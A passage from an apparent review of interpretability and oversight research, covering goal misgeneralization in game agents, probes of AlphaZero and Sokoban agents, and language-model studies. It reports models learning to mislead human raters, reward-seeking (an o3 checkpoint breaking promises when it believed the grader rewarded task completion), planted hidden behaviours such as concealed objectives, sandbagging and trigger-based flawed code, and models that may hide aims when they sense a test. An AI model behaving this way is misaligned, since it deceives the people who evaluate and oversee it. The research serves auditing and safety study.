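When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the most contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. They could see that their corrections had worked on that board, but not that the agent had got worse elsewhere. They still gave their demonstrations the higher rating for showing how feedback had changed the agent, so people's ratings of a display are a poor guide to how useful it is.

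The most contrasting board also led to better final agents, with an average score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the random board and 8.11 for the group that could not refuse updates. However, the system used the true scoring rule to find that board, and a designer who has that rule can calculate which policy is better without asking anyone. Designers without it would need another way to choose what to show people, perhaps by picking the situation in which the two policies' actions differ most. People in the study saw only the agents' behaviour, not their internal workings.

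### Signals from internal activity

Sometimes behaviour gives no sign that a learner is making progress. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, designed a signal for trainers who watch a robot fail repeatedly and wrongly conclude that it isn't learning at all. The signal, called Insight, is an average of recent errors in the robot's predictions:

Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

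where N is the number of recent steps included, here five, and each error is

δ = reward + γ × (value of the next action) − (earlier value of this action)

This is the temporal-difference error, which many reinforcement learning algorithms already calculate to update their values. If a robot predicted 0.2 for reaching an exit and received 1, the error is 0.8. If its other four recent predictions were correct, Insight is 0.8 / 5 = 0.16. A result 0.8 below the prediction would give the same Insight, because the formula ignores the sign.

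In a simulated cleaning task on an 8 × 8 grid, the signal had its highest peaks before the robot began to earn rewards more often, and it continued after the robot's behaviour had settled. That could stop a trainer from giving up too early. But Hilpert and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and they note that experiments must still show whether people understand it and teach better with it. A high reading means that the robot's values are changing, which also happens when a robot learns to exploit a flaw in its rewards. The Tetris experiment also suggests a risk that trainers would try to keep the signal high for its own sake.

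Features from sparse autoencoders are much richer, and people have tried using them to follow a language model's training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a 235-billion-parameter model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They passed transcripts of its games through a second model, looked for features that became more or less active in later transcripts, and had a language model group and describe them. The features therefore describe what the trained model wrote rather than its internal activity.

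Three experts gave the grouped descriptions an average helpfulness rating of 0.85 out of 1. The researchers then tested whether descriptions helped 32 other people tell which of two short extracts came from earlier in training. A description of dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and one of imperial role-play raised it by 35. But a description of the model switching into foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, possibly because several of the pairs contained no foreign language for people to find.

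These figures are imprecise because the 277 responses were spread over 18 descriptions, or about 15 each. More broadly, descriptions that looked helpful did not necessarily help people. Experts gave an even higher rating, 0.90, to descriptions that a language model had written from summaries of the games, but only one of those improved people's accuracy. Language models could also use clues that people couldn't, such as a description of switching languages, which raised the accuracy of language-model judges by 34 points.

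Yan and colleagues, who had time to investigate the features, got more out of them. They compared a successful training run with one that stopped improving. The rewards diverged around step 9, but a feature linked to ending a phase of the game correctly had diverged by step 6. They also found that the model was sending duplicate messages, each of which earned a small reward, and had begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Both findings would be useful to a reward designer, but they come from looking back at two runs, and the researchers did not test whether they could have used the features to rescue the failing run while it was in progress.

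### Why internal detail may not help

A trainer has to use what a display shows to decide what to do next. When a learner moves towards the wrong bin, this is fairly easy, because the trainer can see the mistake and knows which examples would correct it. A table of action values is equally accurate but harder to use, because the trainer has to know how each value will change and what sequence of changes would produce the right behaviour. Adding detail makes the decision harder unless the display also highlights the relevant part.

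When the detail is reduced to a single number, people may try to improve the number rather than the learner. The mismatch score avoided this problem because it improved only when the robot learned what the teacher had intended, but the uncertainty bar could improve while the agent got worse. Designers can check for this in advance by asking whether a careless trainer could improve the number without improving the learner.

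These experiments support showing raters the learner's predictions, or the difference between what they meant to teach and what it learned. None gives a good reason to show raters raw internal values, but none compares raw values with no display, so a benefit remains possible. Designers may do better to choose a learner that responds predictably to feedback, as the dog with γ = 0 did. A team deciding whether to accept an update needs examples of where the new policy behaves differently, and interpretability could help find them even if the team never looks at the features. The participants in these studies had minutes to learn an unfamiliar display, whereas professional auditors have better tools and much more time.

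## Experiments on game-playing agents opened up after training

Researchers have also examined the inner workings of game-playing agents after training to see what the agents had learned from the rewards. A program supplied the scores in these experiments, so the evidence is mostly about reward designers and teams that have to vouch for a finished agent.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The agent learned to play well, and it couldn't rely on memorised routes because a program generated the levels at random.

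The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward function was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards throughout training.

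An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so a simple success rate can hide the failure. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see, which is a better standard of comparison than zero. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at staying alive.

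Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. But in a maze version of the experiment, an agent that learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on that location until the region where cheese could appear was quite large. A designer therefore has to test how much variation is enough.

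The unintended goal can also be to collect an object. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. It sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in the on-screen display of its inventory.

None of these discoveries required looking inside a network, but the researchers did examine the coin agent's *critic*, an output that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. A designer who looked only at these estimates would conclude that the agent was trying to reach the final wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even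 though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The estimates correctly showed that the coin didn't matter, but the researchers needed a behavioural test to show that the policy had learned to go right.

### Looking inside a coin agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already examined a similar agent on ordinary levels. They used *attribution*, which divides the critic's estimate among the features in a hidden layer. Many of these features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

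The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and because the network had no memory, the agent carried on as if the buzzsaw had gone. The network also once mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised the critic's estimate of success from 95% to 98% but did no harm.

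Explanations given after a failure are easy to make up, so Hilton and colleagues tested theirs by editing the network. If a feature detected buzzsaws, removing its influence should make the agent hit buzzsaws without affecting its other skills. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels.

| Version of the agent | Killed by buzzsaws | By enemies moving left | By enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
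| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits had the effects the researchers predicted. (Enemies can change direction, which probably explains the rise in the last column.) But the "blinded" agent must still have had another way to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, a higher rate than the blinded agent's when they were visible.

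The analysis also found that coins raised the critic's estimate, but this model, too, runs past a coin that has moved, so the finding may not mean that the agent valued coins. The attribution described the critic, not the policy, and it came from levels where the coin always appeared at the end. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example of how hard such cases are to interpret. In it, the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of a level comes into view, showing both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Training does not favour either option, because the two objects always appear together.

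Inspection was more useful for the rare failures. A designer could have confirmed the buzzsaw problem by building levels where enemies pass in front of buzzsaws, but would first have needed a reason to build them. Watching the failures closely might have provided that reason, though attribution made the cause easier to see.

Hilton and colleagues also suspected that varied training makes networks easier to interpret. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The average rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000, while success on unfamiliar levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The judges could partly guess which agent they were rating, and they stopped when the trend seemed clear, so the researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If the hypothesis is right, designers who vary the training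 levels will get agents that are better and easier to interpret, but only in the respects they varied.

### A target that researchers could move

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They first looked at its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and found that it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, so nearby cheese attracted the agent even when walls made the route long.

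They then looked at a layer halfway through the network with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 channels, the activity was strongest where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by representing where the cheese is.

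Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Mini and colleagues measured this control by averaging the probability of each step along the direct route to a target. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking it. A team therefore could not assume that disabling the 11 known channels would stop the agent from looking for cheese.

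The behavioural statistics were probably more useful to a designer than the channels. They showed that the agent had at least two goals and roughly when it would pursue each. Studying the network's internals showed how it represents one of these goals and provided an unreliable way to redirect the agent without retraining.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that nobody had designed to plan. The agent was a network that performed three rounds of computation before each move, with no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

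The researchers guessed what a plan would have to contain. For each square of the board, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, if at all, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activity did far better than those trained on the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first version wouldn't work.

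To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probes' directions to the agent's activity so that it represented the long route instead. In levels that tested where the agent walked, it took the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. In levels that tested where it pushed a box, the rate was 56% to 81%. Random directions of similar size also worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so the 56% result is only modest evidence that the agent acts on the plans, but the higher rates are hard to explain otherwise.

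The agents' behaviour had already suggested that they plan, because they solve more levels when they have to wait for a few moves before starting. But a complicated set of learned habits might also benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues found that the agents' internal plans became more accurate during the wait, and that waiting began to help at about the same point in training as the plans appeared. This is good evidence that the extra time helps because the agents use it to plan. It also shows that knowing how an agent uses feedback is not enough to know what it has learned, since a designer could easily have assumed that an agent with no model of the game would only react to the current board.

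A team can easily find out what the agent will do next in Sokoban by copying the game and letting the agent play on, but it can't rehearse most real actions this way. Reading the agent's plan before it acts would be much more valuable in those cases, provided the probes still worked.

### AlphaZero, which knows more than its trainers

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained probes on every layer, at many stages of training, for human chess concepts such as whether a player is in check or can capture the opponent's queen. Many of the concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By about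 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's implicit piece values had come close to those in chess books.

Co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from four stages of training before seeing the other results. He concluded that AlphaZero had learned what the pieces were worth before it learned to judge attacks on the king. The internal analysis showed much the same order. An expert could therefore learn the broad outline from behaviour alone, although few trainers can consult an expert of Kramnik's level. Both methods also relied on concepts that people already had. When McGrath and colleagues broke down the network's activity without choosing concepts in advance, they could not explain most of what they found in the later layers.

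Researchers also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In one well-known opening position, many experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. The rules and rewards were identical, so nobody could have predicted from them which reply a particular network would prefer, but its move probabilities showed the preference.

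Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with worse alternatives. They then looked for the simplest direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ is the activity for the matching position in a worse one. A direction that passes this test may represent a reason for preferring the line, or it may fit only that one position.

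The researchers therefore kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because their directions were not specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones. Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

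| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and worsened on two. However, the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may partly have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general.

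The grandmasters learned from moves, without seeing the directions or any description of the concepts. The researchers used interpretability to choose which moves to teach. They struggled to say what the concepts were, and describe one of them roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. This falls far short of a trainer understanding what the network knows, even though the trainees were among the best players in the world.

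AlphaZero's designers did not need that understanding to train it. The rules of chess determine who has won, so the designers could reward wins without knowing how to achieve them. Training might have gone much worse if human raters had scored individual moves. In one of the puzzles, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Raters would probably have marked that move down. How much a trainer must understand therefore depends heavily on whether the score comes from a reliable result or from someone's opinion of how to reach it.

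### When rewards teach an agent to keep track of its world

Many tasks require an agent to remember something it can't currently see, such as how far it has got through a procedure. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether rewards alone teach agents to do this. Each task was a small machine that moved between hidden states as symbols arrived. In the simplest example, the symbols were 0s and 1s, and the agent earned 1 point if the completed sequence contained an even number of 1s. On average, the agent chose half of the symbols, and the rest were random.

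The best possible score is easy to work out. If the agent controls the last symbol and knows whether the count is odd or even, it can always win. Otherwise it wins half the time. The best average is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

and random play earns 0.5, or 67% of the best. A weak training algorithm stayed at about this level even with five times as much training, and a probe could not find the odd-or-even state in its network. A stronger algorithm reached about 80% of the best score and learned the state only partially. The network was not too small, because it learned the state perfectly when Allchin trained it directly on the right answers.

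Allchin then generated 153 new machines. In 103 of them, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep track from the beginning. Agents failed to learn the state adequately in 86 of these, compared with 20 of the other 50. This may be because the reward arrives only at the end. In the odd-or-even task, one later random symbol makes both results equally likely, so the final reward gives almost no information about whether an early choice was good. A designer who knows the machine's rules can check before training whether any symbol sends two states to the same next state, without any interpretability.

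Only two of the 106 agents that failed to learn the state earned at least 85% of the best score, so a designer could usually tell from the score that something was wrong, but not what. In a task based on barcode checksums, the agent scored badly and the probe did barely better than guessing. In another task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, the agent earned 41% of the best score even though the probe read the state well. The first agent needs help representing the state, perhaps through more informative observations, while the second needs to learn how to act on what it already represents.

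This is the clearest case here of an internal finding that a better behavioural test might not replace. Testers could check whether an agent's choices depend on the hidden state. If the choices don't depend on it, the agent may not represent the state, or may represent it without using it, and its behaviour would be the same in both cases.

### From small agents to large models

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. A maze contains cheese and a hidden machine has a known state, so they could check their probes against the truth. The Sokoban network also keeps the layout of the board in its internal activity, which let Bush and colleagues read its plan square by square. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Researchers have no similar map for finding a language model's goals, and no agreed list of the goals it might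 have.

Methods don't always carry over, even between networks that process images. One technique produces recognisable pictures from the features of a photograph classifier, but it produced only clouds of colour when Hilton and colleagues applied it to their CoinRun agent. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, describes this as a common problem with agents trained by reinforcement. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze study, examines an agent that collects keys and a gem, and calls replication in other environments and architectures the most critical task for future work.

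Game-playing agents also usually learn almost everything they know from rewards, whereas language models have already learned a great deal from text. When Allchin tried the hidden-state tasks on language models, the state was already partly readable on the shorter tasks, and no model earned a high reward without representing the state. These preliminary tests suggest that failure rates in small agents are poor predictors of those in language models. The coin agent shows that a correct reward can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

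The coin agent was also easy to test fairly because it could not recognise a test. A language model can pick up signs of a test from its prompt, and may hide its aims in situations that look like one.

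## Experiments on language models: what behaviour shows and what it hides

Rewards based on human approval may teach a language model to give wrong answers that look right. Such answers can mislead the people who score the model even if it has no hidden aims.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models, now several generations out of date. One wrote programs. The other answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice.

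The researchers wanted rewards that resembled human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

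Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the work came from the model before or after reinforcement training.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
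| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote.

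When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement training itself, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The model in training saw at most 482 tokens of the passage, and a check with GPT-4o indicated that this was too little to determine the answer for 86% to 88% of the questions. When they repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

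Chandna and colleagues then gave full passages to both the model and the general reward model, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Full passages therefore explain most of the improvement, but the other changes also made a difference. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, which had received about a third of its problems in shortened form.

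Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The results with and without the passage both fit the theory that a judge who lacks a relevant fact will reward whatever looks right. A reward model without the passage could only reward persuasive arguments, while one with the passage helped to teach correct answers. The effects Wen and colleagues measured are probably larger than careful training would produce. Still, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

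*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after training on human feedback, over 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. In a test with a marketplace setting, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

Raters in these experiments needed the passage, enough time to read it and, for the programs, better tests. None of the experiments suggests that they needed to understand the network.

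### Two motives that produce the same behaviour

Even when a grader never makes a mistake, a model that tries to please it can earn the same rewards as one that tries to do what the developers intend, so the rewards alone may not show which motive a model has. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these motives apart by changing what a model believes about the grader.

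The researchers define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their test resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, except that it separates what the grader rewards from what the developers want.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easiest, but a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues tried such prompts on GPT-5.5, and in one example the model recognised the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote code to suit the user. A model may also disbelieve an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops.

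The researchers therefore used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on invented documents that treat a claim as true. They generated about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the model couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

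Most of the experiments concerned harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Early attempts, in which the documents gave only one party's preference, failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. A well-intentioned model could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

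To block this inference, the documents have to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and the leadership wants single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants double, leadership single) − R(grader wants single, leadership double)

where R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks. Suppose the shares are 80% and 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that always followed the leadership would have a gap of −100 points, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

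A ten-percentage-point change means more when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%, so for most comparisons the researchers used the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), between the two rates. For 80% and 30%, the difference is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2.

### Checking the method on known motives

A measure of motives is hard to check because nobody knows an ordinary model's true motives. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's freely downloadable model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. For one style choice, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences.

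On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they had trained it less thoroughly than the others, and the original model already favoured the grader. The error still matters, because a false alarm about reward-seeking would look the same. Comparing versions of one model is safer, since any bias in the documents should affect both. On this measure, training had moved the model towards users as intended.

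For a harder check, Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained with rewards on programming tasks until they learned to cheat on the tests. The documents never mentioned those cheats, and Højmark and colleagues had no part in the training. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5, which mildly supports the measure.

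### A promise that depended on the grader

The main results concern o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI had saved copies, or checkpoints, at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 versions of each of four checkpoints, covering every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and EU law, and tested each version's programming style on 14 sets of tasks.

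On average, the gaps in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the documents set against the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed little, so the model had become more responsive to the grader rather than more obedient to authority in general. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets.

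The researchers next tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its programming task. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

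| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The gap is also small early and much larger late in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore hardly changed its behaviour, perhaps because it already expected this, whereas learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it greatly. Both sets of documents brought the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general, so the gap between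 the two copies is more informative than either rate.

Each copy mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted something else. One broke only 9% of its promises although it had learned that the leadership wanted the task finished, and someone who tested only that copy would probably call it trustworthy. The other broke its promises although it had learned that the leadership wanted honesty.

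This is strong evidence about a motive, and it comes entirely from behaviour. The researchers didn't have to find a representation of the grader inside the network or understand how the model weighed one preference against another. But besides watching the model, they had to suspect a particular motive, work out where it would lead to different behaviour, and change the model's beliefs to create that situation. A team with access to the model's weights (its adjustable parameters) could do all of this, but a rater couldn't do any of it.

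The method is less useful for showing that a model isn't reward-seeking, which is what a team vouching for the model needs to show. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that reliably influenced behaviour, so a gap near zero might only mean that the documents didn't work. The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning may have changed the model in other ways, and the researchers didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models across a wide range of unrelated prompts.

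The gap also does not show why a model cares about the grader. A model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid modification so that it can pursue something else later. Models with either motive would follow the grader in these tests, but they might behave very differently once nobody was grading them.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

The o3 experiment began with a suspicion, but a team inspecting a new model may not know what to look for. Researchers study this problem with *auditing games*, in which one group plants an unwanted behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it.

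In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its grading and to conceal this objective. They then ran an auditing game in which four teams with different access to the model's training data and weights searched for the objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game that year, the hidden behaviour was deliberate underperformance, and investigators could not find it from the model's inputs and outputs alone. These games are expensive, and people can't replay one once they know the answer.

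Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are obvious, and others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through 40,000 documents describing it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to it. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

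The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
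| Conversations in which the model writes the user's next message, set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all test the model's behaviour without examining its internals. They worked well because a helper generated many varied prompts, which the investigator rarely did on its own. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have asked the model to continue a piece of text, it never did.

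### Internal tools against well-chosen questions

The investigator also tried five internal tools. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. The third was a sparse autoencoder. The fourth was the logit lens, which turned the activity in a middle layer into a guess at the next word. The fifth was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

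On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the investigator's success rate was three to four points lower with these tools than with chat alone. No tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

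Looking inside the model helped much more in some cases than on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the investigator noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about policy and succeeded in eight runs. The activation oracle led to success in 14 runs, but two of the helper-written tools did so in 15.

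Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools revealed this. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed that clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

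Finding a clue was often not enough to identify the planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to write programs that pass the known tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed a highly relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty did harm, because the models then produced false confessions and the investigator wasted time on them.

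The comparison is somewhat unfair to the internal tools. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle examined the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, without a helper that could choose better ones. A behaviour that appears only with Anthropic staff may leave little trace in a conversation about something else.

In other ways the benchmark may be too easy. Its models learned narrow behaviours from examples and documents, and this kind of training can leave unusually readable traces in a network. Having a model continue a piece of text probably worked best on the document-trained models because it produced text similar to their training documents. A behaviour learned from rewards would have no such documents for the model to reproduce. The results are therefore better evidence about how to organise an audit than about how likely an audit is to find what a model learned through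 reinforcement training.

Wen and colleagues found that a tool that detects deliberately planted behaviour can fail on behaviour that nobody planted. They tried a probe on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. Given one flawed program and one sound one, a probe like this had ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. On their own model, which had learned to write misleading programs from ordinary-looking rewards, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the first model represented its code as flawed, whereas the second may often not have, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

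In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in models' clinical reasoning, with similarly mixed results. All three internal methods helped it find biases about race, but steering made it less successful at finding biases about age. When the auditor relied on questions alone, it did much better if the model tended to mention the bias in its answers (a correlation of 0.79). Questions therefore work best on models that are fairly open about what they are doing, so internal tools have the most room to help with models that aren't.

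### The dispute over how readable networks are

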